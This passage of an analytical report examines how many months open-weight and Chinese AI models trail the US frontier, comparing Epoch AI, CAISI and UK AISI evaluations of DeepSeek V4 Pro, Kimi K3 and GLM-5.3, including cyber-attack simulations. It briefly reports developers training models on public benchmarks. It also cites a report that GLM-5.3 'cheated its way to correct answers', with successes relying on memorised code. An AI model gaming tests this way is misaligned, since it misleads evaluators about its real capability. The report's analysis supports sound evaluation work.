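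The lag runs from the first closed model to reach a level to the first open model to reach it, so the estimate is too short if that closed model wasn't tested and too long if that open model wasn't. Overestimates seem more likely on private tests, where evaluators often skip open models. Epoch AI's index is missing some closed models because companies sometimes hold back their best ones, which shortens the measured lag. But its May table also has no score for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which had been out for a month. If V4 Pro would have beaten Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI's lag for May is too long.

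Ihle tried to deal with missing models by asking, for every level on every test, whether the recorded models were plausibly the first to cross it. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgments and wrote essentially all the code. Ihle checked the judgments and overruled several, each time restoring a data point that Opus had rejected. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because it depends on whether the doubtful points lacked a closed model or an open one. With only about 110 points, a few such decisions could move the curves. The data, the code and the reasons for each judgment are public, so another analyst could repeat the study without the doubtful points and see how much the results change.

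### The gap that R1 did not close

WeirdML, which Ihle runs, tests how well models solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code. It is one of the cleaner series because its questions are private and one evaluator runs every model the same way, though it measures a narrow skill and relies on outside hosts for open models. It is also one of the 17 benchmarks in the larger study, so it cannot independently confirm that study's findings.

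*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) used 19 WeirdML tasks to trace the gap from GPT-4 onwards. The first open model to match GPT-4 was Llama 3.1 405B, after 13 months. Epoch AI's 2024 report put this lag at 16 months. The 2025 figure is shorter because it counts from GPT-4's June 2023 version, the earliest one still available that could handle long enough inputs for the test.

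OpenAI's o1-preview then put closed models well ahead in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, but it did not close the gap on WeirdML. The improved R1 of May 2025 still scored below o1. Models from three other Chinese developers roughly matched DeepSeek over the summer but did not surpass it, so open models still had not caught up eleven months after o1-preview. Ihle later described a WeirdML score of 43 percent as comparable to o1, at a time when GPT-5.3 scored 79 percent.

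The low point of January 2025 reflects only the levels that R1 had crossed, with a gap of a little over four months each. The threshold clock recorded nothing for the levels that o1 had reached and R1 had not, because no open model had crossed them yet. When one does, the method assigns the long gap to that later date, so some of the widening since January 2025 may consist of gaps that opened in 2024. Comparisons between dates are still fair, because Ihle's method leaves out unfinished gaps at every date. As a forecast for WeirdML, though, the January reading would have been badly wrong. It implied that open models would match o1 within four months, but they still had not done so in August.

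Later measurements fall between the public and the private figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes a September 2026 test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. The test is small, with 60 photos from three pieces of furniture, but Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills is similar, at six to seven months. The tie rule and training on public tests make the shortest estimates too short, while hosting, leaks and luck probably make the private ones too long. For general capability, a lag of six to nine months seems easier to defend than three or ten. A modeller could start with that range and check whether the conclusions hold at four and twelve months.

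## DeepSeek V4 Pro: one Chinese model, several measured lags

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the lag between the two countries resembles the lag between open and closed models. Its measured size depends just as much on the choice of tests. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 23 April 2026, and within about a week there was evidence for placing it two months, three to six months or eight months behind the American frontier.

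### How CAISI scored it

The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) ran V4 on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then fitted the one-parameter IRT formula to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. The seven extra benchmarks presumably link V4 to older models that were never run on the newer benchmarks.

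CAISI fits individual tasks, whereas Epoch AI fits whole benchmarks. CAISI gives each task its own difficulty but all tasks the same slope, and it chose this version because it is simple and predicts well. All domains have equal weight, as do the benchmarks within each domain. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, is the only benchmark in its domain, so it counts for a fifth of the total, while each of the three mathematics benchmarks counts for a fifteenth.

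CAISI used two of the nine benchmarks as held-out tests, whose questions developers should not have been able to train on. One is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation keeps and which only a few outside parties may have seen. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built. The model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new program passes.

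CAISI reports the fitted abilities on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 received 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 received 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received 1,260. GPT-5.5 is thus 460 points ahead of V4, and

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

so its odds on any given task are about 14 times V4's. If V4 has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. If V4's chance is 10 percent, GPT-5.5's is 61 percent. The formula also implies that for every task that V4 solves and GPT-5.5 fails, there are 14 where the reverse happens. Opus 4.6 has a smaller advantage over V4, about 3 to 1. The scores of V4 and GPT-5.5 each have a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the 14 could be anything from 11 to 18.

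Only one of the nine benchmarks has a gap in total scores as large as 14 to 1 in odds, and on that one GPT-5.5 got everything right. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 44 percent, which is only 4.5 to 1. Smaller gaps like this are what one would expect if a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 has a 98 percent chance of success on a third of the tasks, 50 percent on another third and 2 percent on the rest, so it scores 50 percent overall. If GPT-5.5 had 14 times V4's odds on every task, it would score about 72 percent overall, and the ratio calculated from the total scores would be only 2.6 to 1.

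### From 800 points to eight months

CAISI estimated a backward-looking lag in two ways. It found that the American model closest to V4 in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a little over eight months before V4. It also fitted a straight line to each country's successive record holders, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

CAISI also produced the two-month figure, using DeepSeek's data. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looks about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a newsletter post, lists some of these results. V4 scored 93.5 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, against 88.8 for Opus 4.6, and its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was 3,206, against 3,168 for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek also reported an unflattering result, a score of 57.9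 on a test of factual recall where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6.

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that V4 is about three to six months behind the frontier, not two. On reasoning tests, the model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek also used an unpublished internal test to evaluate V4 as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools. V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. This suggests a lag of five to seven months, not far from CAISI's estimate of eight.

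Outside commentary leaned the same way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats DeepSeek's figure of three to six months as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. *DeepSeek V4*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes the same range but adds that the gap feels longer.

### Where the difference arises

These are CAISI's scores, in percent of tasks solved except in the last row.

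| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated) |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
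| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Overall score | | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

In mathematics, V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests and was at most three points behind GPT-5.5. On these tests alone, there is almost no lag. But OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so three points are worth about one problem, and the format of the answers can change scores by more than that. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used a prompt supplied by the developer. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. In the same evaluation, GLM-5.2 outscored Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by 98 to 95 on SMT 2025, but scored 42 against Mythos Preview's 80 on PortBench.

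The gaps are much larger on the two held-out tests, and nearly the same size on both. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 34 on PortBench, and it trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 and 16. Training for public tests could explain this, and it is also the suspected reason open models lag further on private ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes such training as standard practice across the industry, with many companies buying training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

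Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, according to CAISI's July report, and V4 trailed badly there too. V4's large deficits are all on tests where even GPT-5.5 failed at least a fifth of the tasks, so part of the pattern is that hard tests leave room for a gap. FrontierScience doesn't quite fit either explanation. It is public and far from saturated, yet V4 scored two points above Opus 4.6. V4 may be better at science questions than at long programming jobs and unfamiliar puzzles.

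CAISI had seen a similar split in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It reported that the model scored 93 percent on SMT 2025, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5, but 56 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.

The IRT formula makes hard tests count for more than their nominal weight. If a model has probability p of solving a task, the information the task gives about the model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model has a 50 percent chance of solving the task and 0.04 when it has a 96 percent chance. Mathematics therefore affects V4's score much less than abstract reasoning does, though both have the same weight in CAISI's fit. This is reasonable, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them, but it means the eight-month lag mostly reflects V4's performance on puzzles, agentic programming and cyber tasks.

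The overall score combines different skills. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 199 points overall even though it scored slightly higher on four of the nine benchmarks.

### The longer record

Epoch AI's series comparing the US and China covers 2023 to December 2025 and puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one index point as equal. This rule is stricter than the significance test behind the four-month figure for open models.

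A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then drops suddenly. It reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The seven-month average is therefore a poor guide to the lag on any particular date. In mid-December 2025 the best Chinese model in the data was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had 146.8, so the lag was already eight months. With a tolerance of 1.5 points instead of one, o3 would have counted as matched, and the lag would have been about six months or less.

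Epoch AI estimates a four-month lag for open models and CAISI's estimate is eight months, but the two organisations mostly agree about the size of the capability gap and differ in how they convert it into months. Epoch AI describes the average gap of 8 points as similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart. CAISI likewise placed V4 at the level of GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 led.

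Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months, two fewer than for V4. The lag was even shorter on cyber tests alone. China may really have gained two months, but CAISI also changed its tests. The July fit used 15 benchmarks instead of 16. It left out ARC-AGI-2, where V4 had done poorly, and added a new cyber benchmark. On PortBench, which both evaluations included, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and V4 43.8 percent, a difference well within the error. Without a numerical score for V4 on the new scale, it is hard to say how much of the shorter lag is due to the model rather than the changed tests.

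Later evidence is mostly second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap has probably grown since, because Anthropic has released a stronger model. Under the backward-looking method, the gap would grow automatically unless a new Chinese model came out in the meantime.

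Whether the gap is widening is less certain than how large it is. In CAISI's chart for V4, the American line rises faster than the Chinese one, so the gap widens. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has stayed roughly constant. Each country has only a few record-setting models, so one strong release near the end of a straight trend line can change its slope. In a race model, it is defensible to use a lag of six to eight months for general capability in 2026, but not to use a rate of widening taken from these charts.

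### What "2.7 percent behind" means

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI, reported a gap that looks far smaller. According to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the gap was 2.7 percent in March 2026, when Opus 4.6 had a leaderboard rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model was Dola-Seed-2.0. The ratings appear to come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question.

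A lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 rating points. If the leaderboard uses the usual scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, voters would prefer Opus 4.6 to its rival about 56 percent of the time. That win rate is meaningful, but the percentage lead isn't, because these ratings, like IRT scores, have no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, the same 40-point lead would become 8 percent.

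Near-parity in votes is compatible with CAISI's 14 to 1 result, partly because the two comparisons used different models but mainly because they used different tasks. A voter who asks two models for an email will have trouble telling them apart if both write it well, even if only one of them can port a program. In the Stanford figures, the gap was larger in March 2026 than in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 percent, or about six points, so those figures don't show China catching up either.

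In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench, against 83.4 for an Anthropic model. The gap had been 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May. A ratio makes sense for benchmark scores, unlike ratings, but its size depends on whether it compares points earned or points lost. If the scores are read as shares of a possible 100 points, V4.1 Flash lost 14 percent more points than the Anthropic model.

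The Artificial Analysis index gives a very different result. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 points on it and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28 percent. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat.

Ranks are no better as a measure of the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world on that index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Its rank fell because several American companies had released new models.

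### Objections to the official figure

The most detailed criticism of CAISI's evaluation comes from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the Interconnects newsletter. They trace the large difference in overall scores to three benchmarks and question each. PortBench is private to CAISI. CAISI ran only a subset of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 and estimated the rest with the IRT model. On ARC-AGI-2, it averaged the scores across tasks, unlike the official leaderboard.

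The complaint about PortBench is partly fair, because outsiders can't check whether its tasks are sound or happen to suit American models. CAISI has promised a fuller description, but developers can train on any test that outsiders can inspect. ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI did not write, provides a partial check, and V4's deficit there is almost identical to its deficit on PortBench. The different averaging on ARC-AGI-2 applied to all the models, so it is unlikely to have created a 33-point gap. The estimated cyber score is a weaker part of the evaluation, because cyber is a fifth of the total and CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only cyber benchmark that CAISI listed for V4.

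Brand and Lambert also object to the simple test setup. CAISI gave each model the same basic agent program and a fixed budget of one million weighted tokens on PortBench. (A token is a short piece of text, and CAISI counts output more heavily than input.) In practice, people run models in more elaborate programs such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in such programs. Brand and Lambert note that benchmarks like these make porting software look beyond current models, although the developers of Bun, a programming tool, moved a million lines of its code from one language to another.

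CAISI used the same setup for every model so that the results would be comparable. If better programs multiplied every model's odds by the same factor, the 460-point gap would not change. The simple setup overstates V4's lag only if it lowers V4's odds more than GPT-5.5's, and it could instead lower GPT-5.5's more. Rerunning PortBench with each model in its developer's preferred program would test this. The two critics disagree about the likely answer, since Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

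CAISI weights its five domains equally, but that choice is as much a matter of judgment as any other. Someone interested in automated AI research might give most of the weight to software and none to school mathematics competitions, which would probably lengthen V4's lag. An employer who wants answers to science questions would find a much shorter lag. CAISI could largely resolve this by publishing a separate lag for each domain, as it later did for cyber.

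CAISI is a US government office evaluating a rival country's models, and The Decoder suspects it has a political agenda. The suspicion has some basis. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, with a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that one new head was ousted after four days in April and the next resigned in July after three months.

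CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. It also ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score of about 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, which makes a hosting fault unlikely. These are good safeguards against some kinds of bias. The advance commitment prevented CAISI from dropping a test because V4 did well on it, but CAISI could still have chosen tests on which Chinese models were likely to do badly. It had known since its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's largest deficits were in software engineering and cyber. The set of benchmarks also changed between May and July, so it is not a consistent measure from one evaluation to the next.

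But CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models, which suggests that it isn't only trying to embarrass China. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In July it judged GLM-5.2 probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. Khanna also complains in his letter that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If political pressure always worked against those models, one would expect CAISI to have kept publishing them.

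## Kimi K3 and the cyber tests: the lag depends on the skill measured

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, some commentators concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* contrasted the new model with the usual estimates of a six-to-12-month lag, such as CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4 Pro. In Arena's test of front-end coding, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 37 days before K3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week before K3.

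In its launch post, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI itself acknowledged that the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. But scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work, and that none tests cyber skills, long inputs or serious mathematics.

The table shows how far K3's lag varied from test to test on the day of its announcement.

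| Test | K3's position among American models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | ahead of all | none |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, private) | just below Claude Fable 5 | a little over 1 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
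| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | below GPT-5.2 Pro | more than 7 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) produced the results in the first three rows. AA-Briefcase's files and tasks are private, and private tests gave the longest lags for open models in Ihle's study. Yet *Kimi K3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that K3 came within 31 rating points of Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase. If the ratings use the usual scale, a judge would prefer Fable 5's work only about 54 percent of the time. So private tests don't always show a long lag, and the skill being tested matters too. Moonshot may have put most of its effort into agentic work, and training on American models' outputs may have helped some skills more than others.

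### Brackets and trend lines

For each of the two indexes, scaling01 gives a range by measuring K3's lag behind the American record holders that scored just below and just above it. On the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 scored 57, these were Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, and Fable 5, released 37 days before. The range is therefore 1.2 to 1.6 months, and interpolating between the two scores gives 1.5.

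K3 had no official score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) yet, so scaling01 estimated it at 155.53 from early results. That was just above GPT-5.3 Codex, released 161 days before K3, and well below GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days before K3. Interpolating between the two gave a lag of 5.3 months, close to the upper end of the 133-to-161-day range.

Epoch AI has since scored K3 itself, at 157.33 points in its data of 1 September, nearly two more than in the early estimate. K3 is still between the same two American models, but the interpolated lag falls to 4.9 months.

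The bracket is less than a month wide, but it accounts only for the uncertainty from the weeks between American releases, not for the error in K3's own score. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for K3 runs from 154.74 to 159.70. On Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, the lower score corresponds to early December 2025 and the upper one to mid-April 2026, which are 7.3 and 3.1 months before K3's announcement.

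The two indexes also differ less on K3 than the lags suggest. Artificial Analysis describes K3 as comparable to Opus 4.8, and Epoch AI's index puts K3 only 0.4 points below it. The indexes differ mainly in how they rank the American models. Opus 4.8 never held the record on Epoch AI's index, because GPT-5.4 Pro had scored higher in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April. K3 can therefore be level with a seven-week-old model and still be about five months behind the frontier.

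OpenAI's Pro models use more computing power on each answer than its standard ones. Without the Pro models, K3 would fall between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, and the lag would be 2.8 to 4.4 months. An analyst measuring the best that American companies can do should include the Pro models, while one comparing products at similar prices might not. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. By scaling01's count, agentic work and short programming tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

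scaling01's preferred measure, the distance between the two countries' trend lines, gives a lag of 6.1 months on the ECI and 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index, both longer than the brackets. A bracket depends on three models, whereas a fitted line averages over many. If K3 is unusually strong for its date, or the American models nearest to it were unusually weak for theirs, the bracket will be shorter than the distance between the lines.

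Later Chinese releases help show which method was more useful. scaling01 wrote that they would reveal whether K3 was a real break in the trend or an outlier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max followed on 2 August with 156.42 points, and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro on 13 August with 155.18, six points more than the April version. Two other Chinese companies had therefore come close to K3 within a month, so it was not an outlier. But no Chinese model in Epoch AI's September data beat it, and by 1 September the same bracket had grown to between 5.9 and 6.8 months. The trend-line lag of 6.1 months had looked too long on launch day but was a good guide to the following weeks.

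### When will a Chinese model match Mythos Preview?

scaling01 also tried to forecast when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners. Epoch AI has not published a score for that model, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161 points, with a 90 percent interval from 158 to 166. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

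The 11 months are an estimate of the total length of Mythos Preview's lead. When K3 appeared, 100 days of that lead had passed, which left 7.7 months. A modeller who asks in July how much time the leader has left should use 7.7 months.

scaling01 gives a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months, but this treats Mythos Preview's score as known exactly. The leading Chinese companies gain around 14 to 16 points a year. At 14 points, a true score of 158 would bring the match forward by 2.6 months, and a true score of 166 would delay it by 4.3 months. The honest range is therefore a good deal wider.

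The national forecast of March also conflicts with the separate lines scaling01 fits to individual companies. Moonshot's line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's on 31 December, between eight and nine months after Mythos Preview's announcement. China's best score can't be lower than Moonshot's, so China would match Mythos Preview as soon as Moonshot did. The company lines may be too steep, because scaling01 picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, and some of their recent speed may be luck.

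In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, K3 was still the best Chinese model and no Chinese model had reached 161. That doesn't settle the matter, because none of the forecasts was for a date that early. Even the early end of Z.ai's range was 24 October.

Anyone checking the forecast later will also have to adjust the target. scaling01 considered Mythos Preview roughly equal to Fable 5, which had about 160 points when the forecast was made and has 162.48 in the September data. Assuming Mythos Preview's score would have risen by the same amount, the target is now about 163.5. A Chinese model that scores 161 on the newer scale would still be about two months short of it.

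### Which date to count from

An analyst could measure Mythos Preview's lead from at least three dates. Anthropic's employees had access from 24 February, selected partners had access from 7 April, and the public could use Fable 5, a model of similar general capability, from 9 June. If a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027, the lead will have lasted 12.4 months from the first date, 11 from the second and 8.9 from the third.

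scaling01 chose the official date of 7 April, partly because nobody outside the companies knows when other models became available internally. It's also uncertain whether the version that employees used in February was the one Anthropic later tested and announced. These are good reasons for consistency, but lags between released models will still be too short if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add a month to the gap.

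Using Mythos Preview's internal date changes K3's backward-looking lag only slightly. On public dates, the American frontier passed K3's level with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. If the February version of Mythos Preview was already as good as the announced one, the frontier had passed that level by 24 February, and the lower end of the bracket would rise from 4.4 to 4.7 months. Internal dates for other American models could raise it further, while an internal date for K3 would lower it.

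A withheld model has a much larger effect on a forecast, because it raises the level that the follower must reach. It also changes the leader's estimated rate of progress. Anthropic gains 25 points a year on the ECI with Mythos Preview included and 18.1 without it, according to scaling01's estimates.

scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and that their release would have ended the talk of China catching up. OpenAI announced the rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, seven weeks after K3's launch. That fits the suspicion, although it doesn't show how capable the model was in July.

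The right date depends on how the lead works in the race model. If a company gets its lead by using the AI model for its own research, the lead starts when its employees get access. The public date is more relevant if rivals learn by studying the AI model's answers, because diffusion can't properly start until they can use it. A modeller might therefore need the internal date to measure lead persistence and the public date to measure δ.

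Followers' models also have more than one release date. Moonshot put K3 on its own service on 16 July and, according to SemiAnalysis, released the weights on 27 July. Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August but delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A difference of eleven days or two weeks hardly matters for a six-month lag, but it is a large share of the 1.2 to 1.6 months by which K3 trailed on the Artificial Analysis index.

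### Lags on cyber tests

The lag in cyber skills is worth estimating separately because people can use these skills to repair software or attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first public estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's internal tests had shown lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

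AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, that range from beginner to expert difficulty. Each model had five attempts per task. In the second, a model must carry out a long attack on a simulated computer network by itself. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

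On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These two gaps are the ends of AISI's range.

V4 Pro fits the range less well. It matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at cyber tasks even when Anthropic released it. V4 Pro's lag on the network must therefore be longer than seven months, which is no improvement on the 2025 figures. The evidence that open models are catching up is stronger for narrow tasks than for long attacks. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it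 loses track of a long plan.

CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 using different tests. It found that the model lagged by six months overall but had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released only 4.3 months earlier.

Cost complicates these comparisons. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with a fixed budget could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so its results probably underestimate their ability slightly.

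### K3 in the simulated network

K3 appeared too late for that study, so AISI and CAISI tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with GLM-5.2 and the best American models. In The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

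These are gaps in scores, and UK AISI and CAISI did not give a lag in months for K3. The results show that K3 was much further behind the best American models in cyber skills than in office work. The size of the gaps is less certain, because the evaluators could run only a few tests given how K3 was hosted, and their overall cyber score for the model is based on ExploitBench alone.

K3's average on the simulated network includes one attempt in which it finished all 32 steps, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. The two most reliable closed models finished all the steps in six and seven of their ten attempts. If an attacker can make many attempts, one success in ten matters more to a defender than the average. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success there doesn't mean K3 could do the same to a well-protected company.

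UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off to find their full capabilities. This is the right comparison for measuring one developer's lead over another, but it is less suitable for estimating what criminals can use, because the public versions of the American models have those safeguards on. An open-weight model can therefore be less capable than the American models and still be the first to give criminals a particular skill.

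### GLM-5.3 and three different lags

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a partial test of whether open models could repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Anthropic ran both models on ExploitBench and counted 50 full successes in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 in 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference of six successes could easily be due to chance.

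By this test, the Chinese model matched Mythos Preview 4.2 months after Mythos Preview was announced. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, anyone could download a model with this ability 4.7 months after that announcement. The lag from Anthropic's first internal use to the release of the weights is 6.1 months. All three lags are far shorter than scaling01's 11 months, but scaling01 was forecasting general capability, and a developer may copy one skill long before it catches up in the rest.

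Epoch AI's estimate uses a wider set of tests. GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had been six to seven months before, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026. The underlying score, the Cyber ECI, combines several cyber benchmarks, many of which are not part of the general index. Counted back from August, six to seven months leads to January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview's announcement. So GLM-5.3 probably matches Mythos Preview on some cyber tasks without matching it across the field. (The lag of six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 that Tom's Hardware attributed to Epoch AI may be this same cyber estimate rather than one for general capability.)

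The security company Irregular found a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the company's best result for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2. That model came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

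The shortest of these lags may be an underestimate, because models can rely partly on what they remember from training. In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that its researchers had planted in open-source code. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs they examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models. But a follower trained later than the leader has had more time to absorb published code and discussions of known flaws, which could help it match the leader on a public benchmark such as ExploitBench without being as skilled. A test built on flaws discovered after both models had finished training would remove this advantage.

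Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells closed models, and evidence that open ones are dangerous supports its case for restricting access. But it gains nothing commercially by reporting that a cheaper rival equalled one of its best models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that CAISI's own assessment on 17 September also named GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That supports GLM-5.3's rank among open models but not the claim that it equalled Mythos Preview.

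### The lag as preparation time

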